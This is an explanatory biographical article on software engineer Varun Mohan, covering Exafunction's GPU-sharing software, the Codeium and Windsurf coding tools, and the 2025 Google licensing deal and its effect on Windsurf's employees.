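# Varun Mohan: from MIT and Nuro to Codeium, Windsurf and Google DeepMind

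## MIT, Nuro and the founding of Exafunction

Varun Mohan is an American software engineer who leads Antigravity, Google DeepMind's platform for AI-assisted programming. He finished two degrees at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2017, joined the self-driving company Nuro in early 2018, and founded Exafunction with Douglas Chen in June 2021. The company changed its product and name twice, first to Codeium and then to Windsurf, and Mohan ran it until he moved to Google in July 2025.

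Mohan is best known for three kinds of programming tool. Codeium began as code completion, in which a model suggests the next words or lines while a programmer types. Windsurf is an integrated development environment (IDE), an application for writing, running and testing code, with a built-in coding agent. A coding agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands. Antigravity is a platform on which a programmer hands work to several agents and manages them. Exafunction originally sold software that let other companies run their AI models on fewer chips.

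### MIT and Douglas Chen

Mohan came to engineering through competitive mathematics. He told podcast host Alejandro Cremades that in seventh grade he qualified for a national contest that takes about 250 students. He spent nine hours over two days on six problems and scored one point out of 42, which was the median.

Mohan earned a bachelor's in electrical engineering and computer science and a Master of Engineering in computer science from MIT, according to his Google Cloud speaker biography. MIT News dates both degrees to 2017 but lists the second as an "SM", MIT's abbreviation for a Master of Science. The Master of Engineering is more likely right, since that is the degree MIT's computer science department offers to its own undergraduates who stay on. NDTV's *All About Varun Mohan, The Windsurf CEO Hired By Google* (2025) lists three internships: data infrastructure at Quora in 2016, storage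 software at Cloudian in early 2017, and machine learning systems at Databricks later that year.

Accounts differ on how Mohan met Chen. Some call the two MIT classmates, and MIT News puts both in the class of 2017. Mohan told Cremades that he has known Chen since middle school, and said the same in the April 2025 interview transcribed in Metacast's *Building a magical AI code editor used by over 1 million developers* (2025). These accounts can both be true, but Mohan's is the better source for where they first met. According to Kleiner Perkins' *Windsurf* (2025), a partner at the venture firm got to know both men at MIT, where the three bonded over their years in math competitions. While Mohan was at Nuro, Chen worked on augmented and virtual reality at Meta. Kleiner Perkins describes his work as machine learning infrastructure at Oculus, Meta's headset business.

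### What Mohan did at Nuro

Dave Ferguson and Jiajun Zhu, two former engineers from Google's self-driving project, founded Nuro in 2016 to deliver goods in vehicles with nobody inside. They unveiled the first one in January 2018, according to the research firm Sacra. Mohan arrived at about that time. According to Cremades, he was one of the first 15 engineers. He was tech lead for autonomy infrastructure by August 2019 and became a manager in 2020.

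In Latent Space's *97% Cheaper, Faster, Better, Correct AI*, a podcast interview from March 2023, Mohan described the job as managing "large scale offline deep learning infrastructure". Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on examples, and a self-driving vehicle relies on such networks to detect surrounding objects and predict how they will move. "Offline" refers to the computing done in data centers, away from the vehicle, where engineers train the networks and test each new version of the driving software on recorded and simulated trips before it goes on the road. Most of this runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Simulation requires a lot of inference, which is running a trained model to get outputs, because the detection and prediction models have to process every simulated second just as they would a real one. An infrastructure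 team builds the system that spreads this work over the available chips and keeps it running.

Mohan says the work shaped how he later judged AI models. Driving software has many parts, each containing a learned model, so its behavior is hard to predict, and testing it on public roads can hurt people. Engineers therefore had to build good simulations and score each change in them before testing it on roads. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *Building Windsurf with Varun Mohan* (2025), he explained how his company took the same approach to coding models. He considered their scores in programming contests a poor guide to their usefulness.

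To test a model, Mohan's engineers searched open-source projects for past changes that added both new code and tests for it, and rewrote the description of each change as a brief statement of its purpose. They gave the model the old code and that statement, then checked whether it found the files that the original programmer had changed, formed the right plan for those files, and edited them correctly. They then ran the tests. They also counted unnecessary steps, because a person has to wait through each one. Mohan said that a new model could go through tens of thousands of projects this way in minutes.

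Code is unusually well suited to this kind of evaluation because, as Mohan pointed out, it can be run, and a passing test is strong evidence that a solution works. The earlier checks are less reliable because they would penalize a model for editing different files from the ones the human chose, even if its solution was just as good.

Mohan left Nuro because driverless vehicles were taking too long to reach the public. He told Cremades that he wanted to build a product that people would soon use "at a massive scale".

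### The bet behind Exafunction

Mohan and Chen started from the belief that deep learning would spread well beyond vehicles, into finance, defense and healthcare, and that the companies adopting it would run it badly. Mohan had seen at Nuro how hard the infrastructure was to build and maintain, and he thought even the most sophisticated companies struggled with it. He considered their engineers capable, but their aim was to train and run a model, and getting the most out of the hardware was a separate problem.

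In his self-driving work, Mohan had dealt with perhaps tens of model architectures (the ways a network's layers connect), including convolutional, recurrent and graph networks and others built for particular sensors. Each made different demands on the hardware, and cloud providers kept adding new types of chip. The business case also assumed that every industry would end up with a similar variety of models, so a specialist could work out how to run them all and sell the result many times over. GPUs were also scarce in 2021, which made wasting them a bigger problem.

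An obvious objection was that the companies with the largest GPU bills were also the ones best able to do without Exafunction. Jiang, Ramachandran and colleagues partly concede this in *Exafunction supports Amazon Web Services Inferentia to unlock best price performance*, a post that Exafunction's engineers wrote with Amazon's cloud division. They acknowledge that many large companies had already dealt with these inefficiencies by building internal teams, but reply that most companies can't justify such a team for something outside their main business. That seems fair for a robotics company with thousands of GPUs and no wish to become a cloud specialist. The number of such companies would depend on whether the variety of models kept growing, and Mohan later concluded that it would not.

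### Why a GPU sits idle

A program that labels objects in recorded driving video might read a frame from storage and prepare it on an ordinary processor (a CPU). It then copies the frame to the GPU, which runs the model and returns the result to the CPU. The CPU records the result and fetches the next frame. The GPU works only while it runs the model, but because the program has reserved the whole chip, no other program can use it the rest of the time.

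CPUs mostly don't have this problem. Engineers package each program with everything it needs in a container, and many containers can share one CPU and gradually fill up its time. Mohan told Latent Space that one container usually has a GPU to itself, and that people underestimate how much more the chip could do.

Evidence from outside Exafunction supports the diagnosis. *Enabling Efficient GPU Orchestration for AI Inference at PREP EDU*, a case study from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, reports that PREP EDU often used only 10–20% of its GPUs' capacity when it assigned them in fixed shares. NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, also warns that a chip dedicated to one model is underused when demand is low. Both organizations had reason to stress the waste because they were promoting software for sharing GPUs, but that software wasn't Exafunction's, so they had no reason to favor the company.

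Exafunction's remedy was GPU virtualization, software that separates a program from the physical GPU it uses, so that several programs can share one. The customer's program ran on a cheap machine with no GPU. Exafunction's software picked out the calculations meant for a GPU, sent them over the network to a shared pool of GPUs, and returned the results. It could offload a whole model or a single small GPU routine. If a machine in the pool failed, the software rebuilt the state of the lost GPU on another one. Customers could therefore use spot instances, as the product's SourceForge listing advertised. Cloud providers rent these out cheaply but can take them back.

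Once programs are no longer tied to particular GPUs, a scheduler can run one program's model on a GPU that would otherwise sit idle while another program prepares its next frame. This is called dynamic multiplexing. Two programs that use the same model can also share a single copy of it.

Jiang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which ten programs each make a request every 20 milliseconds. Each request takes 15 milliseconds on a CPU and then 15 on a GPU, and a GPU costs four times as much as a CPU.

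Without sharing, a paired CPU and GPU take 30 milliseconds per request. Requests arrive faster than that, so each of the ten programs needs two pairs. Twenty CPUs at 1 unit each and twenty GPUs at 4 units each cost 100 units. Yet the programs together create only 150 milliseconds of GPU work every 20 milliseconds, enough to occupy 7.5 GPUs, so the twenty GPUs are busy 37.5% of the time. If the programs share GPUs, eight are enough, and each program needs just one CPU. The cost drops to 10 + 32 = 42 units.

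The example also covers Inferentia, Amazon's inference chip, which under these assumptions costs half as much as a GPU and runs the model in 5 milliseconds.

| Setup | Chips needed | Relative cost | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, not shared | 20 CPUs, 20 GPUs | 100 | 30 ms |
| GPUs, shared | 10 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 42 | 30 ms |
| Inferentia, not shared | 10 CPUs, 10 Inferentia | 30 | 20 ms |
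| Inferentia, shared | 10 CPUs, 3 Inferentia | 16 | 20 ms |

On these numbers, switching to the better chip saves more than sharing the old one, although doing both is cheapest. The calculation also makes rather favorable assumptions about sharing. Eight GPUs would be busy 94% of the time, so requests would have to arrive almost perfectly spaced to avoid a queue, and the example allows no time for data to cross the network. Jiang and colleagues ran one real test, with a language model called BERT on Inferentia, and concluded from its speed of 1,140 samples per second that their software added little or no delay. However, they did not report the model's speed without the software, and only one program was using the chip.

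Sharing keeps a GPU busy, but a busy GPU can still use only a small part of its arithmetic capacity because it spends much of its time moving data to and from memory. Engineers call the fraction used "model flop utilization". A neural network is a long chain of operations, such as multiplying, adding and setting negative numbers to zero. When these run separately, each reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its output back. Operator fusion merges neighboring operations so intermediate results stay in the small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, which reduces transfers to and from main memory. Exafunction built compiler software to do this, as well as its scheduler.

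### The 97% case

While interviewing Mohan, Alessio Fanelli, a host of the Latent Space podcast, described an Exafunction customer that had gone from three clients to a single GPU and cut its costs by 97%. Mohan did not dispute the figure and took the case as a sign that even very sophisticated teams had room to improve.

Sharing GPUs cannot account for all of the 97% saving. If three programs that each had a GPU now share one, the GPU bill falls by two thirds. A 97% cut leaves about one thirty-third of the original bill, so something else must have cut the cost by a further factor of about eleven. Faster compiled models and discounted machines could both have contributed, but neither man explained the figure. It is also well above the savings the company usually claims. Jiang and colleagues report savings of over 85% on some large batch workloads. In its April 2022 funding announcement,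 Exafunction promised five to ten times better hardware utilization, which would save 80–90% if costs fell in step. The 97% figure is best read as an exceptional case, and the lower figures also come from the company itself.

### Customers, revenue and funding

Exafunction's main customers were autonomous vehicle and robotics companies running large simulations. These companies closely matched the founders' assumptions. They used thousands of GPUs, and their models were custom-built because a vehicle needs very fast, accurate answers. They also needed a repeated simulation to give the same numbers each time, which makes it harder to move work between machines.

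Mohan told Software Engineering Daily in 2023 that Exafunction had managed more than 10,000 GPUs across the public cloud. Cremades, based on his own interview with Mohan, adds that these belonged to a handful of customers and made up 20% of Google Cloud's GPU inference capacity in several data centers. Both figures come from Mohan himself. By mid-2022, he says, the company had eight employees and positive free cash flow, and it had never hired a salesperson. He put revenue at "a couple million" dollars in the Metacast transcript, and Cremades gives $2–3 million.

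Exafunction's small team could manage so many GPUs partly because its software ran in customers' own cloud accounts, on machines the customers paid for. Revenue still looks small for that many GPUs. If 10,000 had run all year, Exafunction would have earned $200–300 on each, a small fraction of the cost of renting one. Either the customers kept most of the savings or the count was a brief peak, and Cremades does describe it as a peak.

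Investors put in far more than the company was earning. The investment firm Greenoaks led a $3 million seed round in 2021 and then a $25 million Series A, which Exafunction announced in April 2022. Founders Fund joined the Series A. Individual backers included Spencer Kimball of Cockroach Labs, Howie Liu of Airtable and Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at Salesforce. The two rounds add up to the $28 million that Mohan cites, and Cremades's figure of around $20 million appears to be a loose approximation. Sreyas Misra of Greenoaks argued that inference was a recurring cost, that even sophisticated organizations struggled to control it, and that very few engineers could help. Mohan told Cremades that Exafunction had barely spent its seed round by the time it raised its Series B in late 2023, when it was no longer selling GPU software.

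## From Codeium to Windsurf: two changes of product and the reasons for them

### Leaving a business that worked

According to Mohan, Exafunction was making money and had lost no customers when he and Chen gave up GPU software in 2022. In AIM Research's *For Varun Mohan, Insights Are Always Depreciating*, he says they decided over a weekend and began work on the new product that Monday.

Exafunction's bet that companies would use a wide variety of models no longer looked sound. A company that wanted to sort customer reviews into positive and negative, for example, would once have trained its own version of BERT on labeled examples. By 2022 it could ask GPT-3, OpenAI's large general model, and often get a better answer. Mohan expected almost everyone to end up using the same kind of network, the transformer. If they did, he argued in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Varun Mohan*, companies would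 all need much the same infrastructure, and a specialist in running unusual models would have little to sell.

He was right about the models, but his conclusion about the business doesn't quite follow. Companies that ran language models were already asking Exafunction to lower their GPT-3 bills, so standardization created customers too. Infrastructure companies still exist, such as Modal, which rents out GPUs on demand and sponsored the episode of The Pragmatic Engineer on which Mohan explained why he had left infrastructure. He also told AIM Research that he and Chen didn't know how to make the old business much bigger, a simpler reason that fits a company with only a handful of customers.

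They chose coding partly because GitHub Copilot, the best-known code completion tool, had impressed their own engineers. The team wrote a lot of difficult C++ and assumed Copilot couldn't help with it, but then it handled a 500-line file of C++ templates, patterns from which the compiler generates code. Mohan told Latent Space that templates are not logically very complicated but have many rules, which his engineers usually had to look up. He considered Copilot the first language model product that was more than a toy for his team.

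### How Codeium completed code

Codeium's engineers started with open-source models, then trained their own on permissively licensed public code. Salesforce's CodeGen, which Mohan considered the best open model in late 2022, could only continue a text from its end, but programmers often type in the middle of a file, with code above and below the cursor. To teach a model to fill the gap, engineers typically cut training files into a beginning, a middle and an end, and put the middle last. The model still predicts from left to right, but it processes both sides before generating the middle.

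Half-typed words cause another problem. Models process text as tokens (whole words or pieces of words), and "return" almost always appears complete in their training data. When a programmer has typed "retu", the model must supply "rn" and then the rest of the line. Mohan said that models need a good deal of extra training to do this well.

Codeium also searched the project for relevant code and gave it to the model with each request. The search used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for snippets with similar meanings. Mohan claimed in 2023 that Codeium's completions drew on several times as much context as Copilot's. The engineers also limited the length of suggestions. If someone was writing the body of an "if" statement, Codeium would not suggest the "else" branch, because a wrong one would break their concentration.

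All this had to happen almost instantly. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the GPU must read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. By Mohan's rule of thumb, a GPU has over 100 times the computing power of a CPU but only about ten times the memory bandwidth, so one programmer's request leaves most of that computing power idle. Batching lets several requests share each read, but the first to arrive may have to wait for the others. By 2025 Mohan was aiming to produce the first token in 100 to 200 milliseconds. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that an extra 10 milliseconds of delay reduced people's willingness to use the product by percentage points.

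Speed also limited the size of the model. Researchers at DeepMind had found that the best use of a fixed training budget is about 20 tokens per parameter. By that ratio, a model with 2.7 billion parameters would get 54 billion tokens, yet Salesforce trained a CodeGen model of that size on hundreds of billions. Mohan defended the seemingly wasteful extra training because the ideal model for a training budget may be too big to serve quickly. A company pays for training once, but a completion tool runs its model every time someone pauses or types.

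### Free, when Copilot cost $10

Mohan admits that the first version of Codeium was "materially worse" than Copilot and that its only advantage was price. Codeium was free, while Copilot cost $10 a month.

Codeium would have found that price very hard to sustain if it had used another company's model. In March 2023 OpenAI began charging $2 per million tokens for the model behind ChatGPT. Suppose a programmer's typing triggers 1,000 requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens of surrounding code. Those 2 million tokens would cost $4 a day, or about $80 over a month of 20 working days. Codeium paid only for GPU time, and its engineers had spent more than a year learning to waste less of it.

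Codeium was to make its money from companies, which paid to run it on their own servers, so that their code stayed in-house, and to adapt it to that code. In August 2023 Mohan promoted fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own code, as part of this offer. His engineers built a system that trained the model on the customer's GPUs when they were idle and paused training between layers of the network when a request came in. By 2025 he had concluded that fine-tuning gave only a "very modest" improvement compared with better retrieval.

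Mohan was wary of relying on individual subscribers because they could easily switch products. The company added a $10 Pro plan, mostly to cover features that cost more to run, but kept completion free.

### "Quite far" from whole pull requests

In 2023, Mohan judged products built on language models by their speed, the quality of their output, and how easily a user could correct it. Completion passed because a programmer could type over a bad suggestion. A pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review, was much harder to correct. If a model changed ten files and got only two right, finding and repairing the other eight could take longer than doing the work by hand. Mohan thought users would quickly lose trust in such a tool.

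He told Software Engineering Daily that August that models were "quite far" from writing entire pull requests. One reason was the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The window he had in mind held 32,000 tokens, or about four files, which is one five-thousandth of a codebase of 20,000 such files.

That comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty. A programmer doesn't read 20,000 files to fix a bug, and a model that finds the four relevant files may not need the rest. Mohan's stronger objection was that the programmer knows what the change is for, and much of that is never written down. He also cited GPT-4's very poor results in programming contests, though he later considered such results a bad guide to usefulness.

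He gave no date, so the forecast is hard to judge. Fifteen months later, his company released an agent that edited several files at once, although a person still had to review the changes. He had predicted this sort of gradual progress, from functions to files to pull requests.

Mohan also told listeners not to trust everything these tools produced. He suggested writing the tests first so that they could check the generated code by running it. But he warned that it should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because a bad command could erase the user's disk.

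### Building an editor after all

In the same interview, Mohan argued that programmers rarely change IDEs, and that nobody would ever persuade a user of Emacs, an editor from the 1970s, to move to Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code). Codeium therefore offered extensions for every major editor. In November 2024 it launched its own editor, Windsurf.

The company had reached the limits of what Microsoft allowed VS Code extensions to do. Its Supercomplete feature proposed edits to existing code as well as new lines, but extensions had no proper way to display those edits. The engineers had to generate small pictures of the edited code and place them beside the cursor. Mohan says that when they moved the feature to Windsurf, with the same models, users accepted three times as many suggestions. Some of that increase may reflect a difference in users, since people who install a new AI editor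 are probably more willing to accept its suggestions.

He also expected AI to write over 90% of code and programmers to spend much of their time reviewing it. An editor designed for typing would not suit that work. The company also wanted to record programmers' actions, such as opening files and running commands, so that its agent could work out what they wanted without a full explanation.

All this would have mattered little without better models. Mohan's team had been trying to build agents since before 2024 and had failed for many months. *Innovation, not Productivity*, a post by the Codeium team now on the website of Cognition, the company's later owner, credits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the reasoning ability the team had been missing.

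In the Syntax podcast episode *Windsurf forked VS Code to compete with Cursor* (2025), host Wes Bos asked whether Microsoft would eventually add the same features. Mohan conceded that it could, but did not want his product to depend on Microsoft's schedule.

The reversal was only partial. Windsurf is a fork of VS Code, a separate version built from its open-source code, so VS Code users could keep a familiar layout. The company still supported JetBrains editors, which over 70% of developers at some of its customers used, and Mohan never asked Emacs users to switch. Microsoft keeps parts of VS Code proprietary, however, so Mohan's engineers had to write their own versions of several, including the tools for Python and for working on remote machines.

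Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had forked VS Code well before Codeium did. Microsoft owns both VS Code and GitHub, so it could improve Copilot without asking anyone to change editors. Mohan acknowledged GitHub's advantage in distribution but thought a startup could move faster.

### How Cascade worked

Windsurf's agent, Cascade, replaced the chat panel found in most coding tools. The company called its approach a "flow". Its launch announcement, *Windsurf Launch* (Cognition, 2024), contrasted this with copilots, which help with short tasks, and with agents that work alone and return with finished work. Cascade was meant to do larger tasks while keeping track of what the programmer was doing.

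If a programmer asks for a sign-up form, for example, Cascade first looks for similar forms in the project, then checks the design system and configuration files. It plans a series of steps, edits the files, and runs commands to install packages or test the result. The programmer then reviews each proposed change and accepts or rejects it.

An outside model, usually Claude, made the plan. The company's own models found the relevant code and turned the plan into exact edits, which they could do faster and using more of the surrounding code.

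The search relied partly on Riptide, a system that used a language model instead of embeddings. In a second Latent Space interview, in December 2024, Mohan illustrated a basic weakness of embeddings with the example of a user asking for every algorithm in a project whose running time grows with the square of its input. The software computed the embeddings before anyone asked the question, so they were unlikely to capture that property. Riptide ran the language model on thousands of snippets in parallel, using hundreds of GPUs, to rate how relevant each was to the question. The company claimed, based on its own measurements, that Riptide was three times as accurate as the best embedding systems.

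Cascade ran commands on the programmer's own machine, so the danger Mohan had described in 2023 was now practical. At launch, the company dealt with it by making users approve every command. Mohan found this "fairly annoying" and wanted a way to save the machine's state and restore it if the agent made a mistake.

Cascade also weakened the cost advantage that had let the company offer Codeium for free. The company now had to pay for Claude, and it warned in the launch announcement that full access would eventually require a paid plan. Sacra later judged that Windsurf was spending more on running the product than it charged users, mainly because of the cost of outside models.

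In May 2025 the company released SWE-1, its own family of models for software engineering. A month earlier, Mohan had said he could think of no good reason why his company would be the best at planning code changes. SWE-1 makes more sense as a way to reduce the company's spending and dependence on other companies' models. That dependence soon became a problem when Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access to Claude.

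### Funding and users

Kleiner Perkins led a $65 million Series B in late 2023, at a valuation of $500 million. General Catalyst led a $150 million Series C in August 2024, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. With Exafunction's $28 million, these rounds total $243 million, the figure AIM Research cites from the data provider PitchBook. The company renamed itself Windsurf in April 2025, shortly before OpenAI tried to buy it.

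Mohan's usage figures show rapid growth, but they count different things:

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Over 10,000 | Codeium users | Latent Space |
| August 2023 | Hundreds of thousands | Daily Codeium users | Software Engineering Daily |
| December 2024 | Over 800,000 | Users of the Codeium extensions | Latent Space |
| April 2025 | Over 1 million | Developers who had tried Windsurf | Lenny's Podcast |

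In March 2023 Mohan said the number of users was growing 4–5% a day. Even at 4%, 10,000 users would have become about 3.6 million in 150 days, so growth must have slowed considerably by August. The million in the last row includes people who tried Windsurf once and left. Mohan said it had "many hundreds of thousands" of monthly active users.

### Did Windsurf write half of its customers' code?

In June 2025 the podcast 20VC (2025) introduced Windsurf as the source of over 50% of "all committed software across thousands of companies". Committed software is code that a programmer has saved to the project's official history.

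The claim resembles a measure that the company called Percentage of Code Written. The Codeium team explained in Cognition's *The Art of Analytics* that the measure counted lines that a programmer accepted and then committed without changes. If someone accepted five lines and rewrote three, Codeium got credit for two. By this measure, Codeium wrote 44.6% of newly committed code across more than 700,000 individual users.

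This is a better measure than the acceptance rate, which a company can raise by offering only short, safe suggestions. A figure above 50% is plausible given the earlier result, especially once agents were writing whole files. But the company could measure only the work of people who used its software. If half of a customer's programmers used Windsurf and it wrote half of their code, it would have written about a quarter of the customer's code, assuming all the programmers produced equal amounts. The company also began counting Cascade's edits in the same month, according to AlternativeTo's *Windsurf Editor Wave 10 wraps up with Europe cluster*, so earlier and later percentages aren't comparable.

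The share of code also doesn't show how much work the tool saved. Completion often supplies what the programmer was about to type anyway, and a line that survives until the commit can still contain a bug. Mohan pointed out that if writing code takes 30 hours out of 100 and AI cuts that to three, the whole job still takes 73 hours. That would let a programmer do about 37% more work in the same time, which is close to the 30–40% productivity gain he reported at his own company.

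### Do insights lose their value?

Mohan said on Y Combinator's Lightcone podcast in 2025 that "every single insight we have is a depreciating insight", and that a company without new insights is slowly dying. He wanted his company to make its existing product "look silly" every six to 12 months.

The first change of product supports him. Exafunction's founding idea lost most of its value within about a year, but its engineers' skill at running models cheaply became more useful because it made Codeium's free plan affordable. The second change supports him less clearly. Working in every editor was no longer enough by 2024, yet it remained a good way to sell to large companies with many Java programmers. The coding agent failed for months, then worked once other companies had built better models, so that idea gained value with time.

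The pace was also slower than Mohan's rule required. About two years passed between Codeium's first release and the launch of Windsurf, although Codeium added chat and search in that time.

He applied the argument to Windsurf itself, predicting that being first with an agentic IDE would soon matter little. By 2026 its new owner had renamed the editor Devin Desktop and replaced Cascade with an agent that included sandboxing, according to Real Python's *Devin Desktop*. The editor opened on a board for tracking several agents at once, but it still ran on the code that Mohan's team had taken from VS Code.

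## The July 2025 move to Google and the dispute over it

On July 11, 2025, Google hired Mohan and Chen, along with about 40 of Windsurf's roughly 250 employees, and licensed the company's technology. Google did not buy the company, so most of the staff stayed at a business that had lost its founders and many of its researchers. Three days later Cognition, the maker of a coding agent called Devin, announced that it was buying what remained of Windsurf.

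### OpenAI's bid and the loss of Claude

In February 2025 the company, then called Codeium, was discussing a new funding round with Kleiner Perkins at a valuation of $2.85 billion. The round never closed. The TechCrunch article *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid* (Temkin, 2025) cites a person familiar with the round as saying that the company had agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for $3 billion instead. OpenAI had first approached Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, which didn't want to sell.

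Bloomberg reported the agreement in May, in a story that Commersant reprinted as *ChatGPT maker OpenAI reaches agreement to buy startup Windsurf for $3 billion*. The purchase would have been OpenAI's largest acquisition. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, the deal had not closed, and both companies declined to comment.

Because of the news, Windsurf lost its most important supplier. In early June Anthropic gave the company less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all direct access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, according to Windsurf's announcement, now online as Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). Windsurf could still get Claude through other companies that ran the models, but at first not enough to meet demand. Mohan complained about the short notice on X, where he wrote, "We wanted to pay them for the full capacity," as TechCrunch reported in *Windsurf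 says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of the reported sale to OpenAI. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. The reported sale explains the timing better. Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 4 by July 16, two days after Cognition announced its purchase of Windsurf, and a computing shortage is unlikely to have eased at just that moment.

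Mohan was therefore in a weak position by early summer. His company had lost much of its access to Claude because of a buyer that had not yet paid for the company.

### Did Mohan turn OpenAI down?

Accounts of how the OpenAI deal ended contradict each other. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) reports that Windsurf declined the offer, while Boldstart's *When deals fall apart*, an investor's newsletter, says that OpenAI withdrew.

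The only on-the-record explanation came from an OpenAI spokesperson in *OpenAI's $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses* (Garfinkle, 2025). The spokesperson confirmed that the exclusivity period had expired and that Windsurf was free to pursue other buyers. The offer therefore seems to have lapsed before Mohan signed with Google. The statement does not establish whether either side had lost interest or when his talks with Google began.

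Microsoft was the most likely obstacle to OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf. Under a 2023 agreement, Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything OpenAI acquired, unless the two negotiated an exception, according to Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025). Without an exception, OpenAI would have paid $3 billion for technology that Microsoft could use in GitHub Copilot, a direct competitor of Windsurf.

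In June, weeks before the deal collapsed, the Wall Street Journal described a standoff between the two companies over this point, in a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. The explanation was therefore not made up afterward to save face. Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025), based on an interview with Mohan's successor, Jeff Wang, also gives Microsoft's access as the main cause. If that is right, the deal failed largely over a contract that Mohan had no part in and could not change.

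### How a license-and-hire deal works

In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer purchases the whole company and pays all shareholders, including employees. Startup employees usually earn their shares over four years, a process called vesting, and receive none until they have worked there for a year (the "cliff"). Many contracts speed up vesting if someone buys the company. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the parties to a large acquisition must notify US antitrust regulators and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing.

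Google paid for a nonexclusive license to some of Windsurf's technology, which Windsurf could still use and license to others. Google also offered jobs to the people it wanted from Windsurf. Windsurf's investors received money from the license fee and kept their shares, according to Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*. Google took no stake in Windsurf and gained no control over it.

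The clauses that speed up vesting did not apply because nobody had bought Windsurf. Peter Walker of Carta, a company that manages share records for startups, made this point in Carta's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*. The deal's structure spared Google a merger review, but it also removed one of the employees' main protections.

### Where the money went

Google confirmed the hiring and said it was taking no stake, but declined to discuss the price, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Almost every figure therefore comes from unnamed sources.

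| Item | Reported amount | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's total payment | $2.4 billion | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg and Reuters |
| Investors' portion | $1.2 billion | Two unnamed people, to Temkin |
| Pay for about 40 hired staff, including the founders | $1.2 billion | Two unnamed people, to Temkin |
| Cash left in Windsurf | Over $100 million | Unnamed people, to Temkin |
| Cognition's price for the rest | $250 million | Two unnamed people, to Temkin |
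| Windsurf's annual recurring revenue | $82 million | Cognition |

Reuters' source described the whole $2.4 billion as license fees. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, citing The Information, reports that the sum also covered several years of pay for the people Google hired. This fits the split Temkin reported.

That split averages $30 million for each person hired, but most would have received much less because a substantial part went to Mohan and Chen. Some also lost their existing stock grants and had to restart vesting, so they would wait another four years for their full payout in Google shares.

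Temkin puts the investors' return at about four times their money. They had invested $243 million, so $1.2 billion is 4.9 times that, or 4.5 times if they gave up the $100 million left in the company. Temkin's figure is about right if it counts only their profit, before subtracting that $100 million.

Each firm's return varied widely depending on when it invested. Greenoaks, which had backed Exafunction from the start, reportedly turned $65 million into about $500 million, and Kleiner Perkins roughly tripled its money. General Catalyst led the last round at a $1.25 billion valuation, so it would have almost doubled its money in under a year if the deal valued Windsurf at $2.4 billion.

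Windsurf's investors seem to have received what they would have got from a sale at about Google's total price. Greenoaks owned 20% of Windsurf, and if that stake was worth $500 million, the whole company was worth $2.5 billion. The investors' $1.2 billion would then represent roughly half of the shares. In a sale, the other half of the money would have gone to the founders and employees in proportion to their shares, but Google instead paid it as compensation to the people it chose to hire.

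### What the other employees would have received

When the deal became public, many people thought the employees left behind would get nothing. Walker was among the critics but revised his view in Carta's *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*. He wrote that employees would apparently be paid for vested shares, but that the fate of unvested shares was unclear and most of the staff had not yet reached the one-year cliff. Temkin's sources later confirmed that employees hired in the previous year received no payout from the Google deal.

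The early claim that everyone left behind got nothing was probably wrong, but the deal excluded a large group who had expected money from the sale to OpenAI.

Including them would have cost fairly little. Several people told Temkin that the cash left in Windsurf was enough to pay all the remaining employees at the deal's price per share, however recently they had joined. That cash was a little over $100 million, or about 4% of what Google paid. Divided among the roughly 200 people Google did not hire, it averages about $500,000 each. At OpenAI's price, the same shares would have been worth a quarter more.

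An offer from Google didn't guarantee a good outcome either. Prem Qu Nair, Windsurf's second employee, who had worked there for more than three and a half years, wrote that Google's offer expired the same day and that he had to forfeit all his vested shares, according to Business Today's *'I was given an offer that would explode same day'* (2025). He said his payout was worth 1% of what those shares would have been worth, and he joined Cognition instead. Nair withheld the details for legal reasons, so it isn't clear whether he forfeited the shares as a condition of taking the job or as a result of turning it down. In either case, his account suggests that the deal hurt more than just recent hires.

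### Could Windsurf have continued alone?

Windsurf said most of its team would keep building the product for business customers, in an announcement quoted in Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. Wang, previously head of business, became interim chief executive.

Windsurf still had its sales and marketing teams. It also had over 350 business customers and $82 million in annual recurring revenue, according to figures from Cognition that AIwire (2025) reported. Wang told Axios that the research effort that had moved to Google was "very expensive" in both staff and computing, so its departure reduced costs.

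If Wang used the remaining cash to pay employees for their shares, Windsurf would have little left to operate on, and no investor was ready to put in more. One of Temkin's sources thought the company would probably have had to shut down after such a payment. Another said it could have paid everyone and kept going. The first view is more convincing because coding tools are expensive to run. As Axios pointed out, developers always want the newest and most expensive models. Without the payment, Windsurf could probably have survived for a while, but it would have been asking employees to stay at a weakened company for shares of doubtful value.

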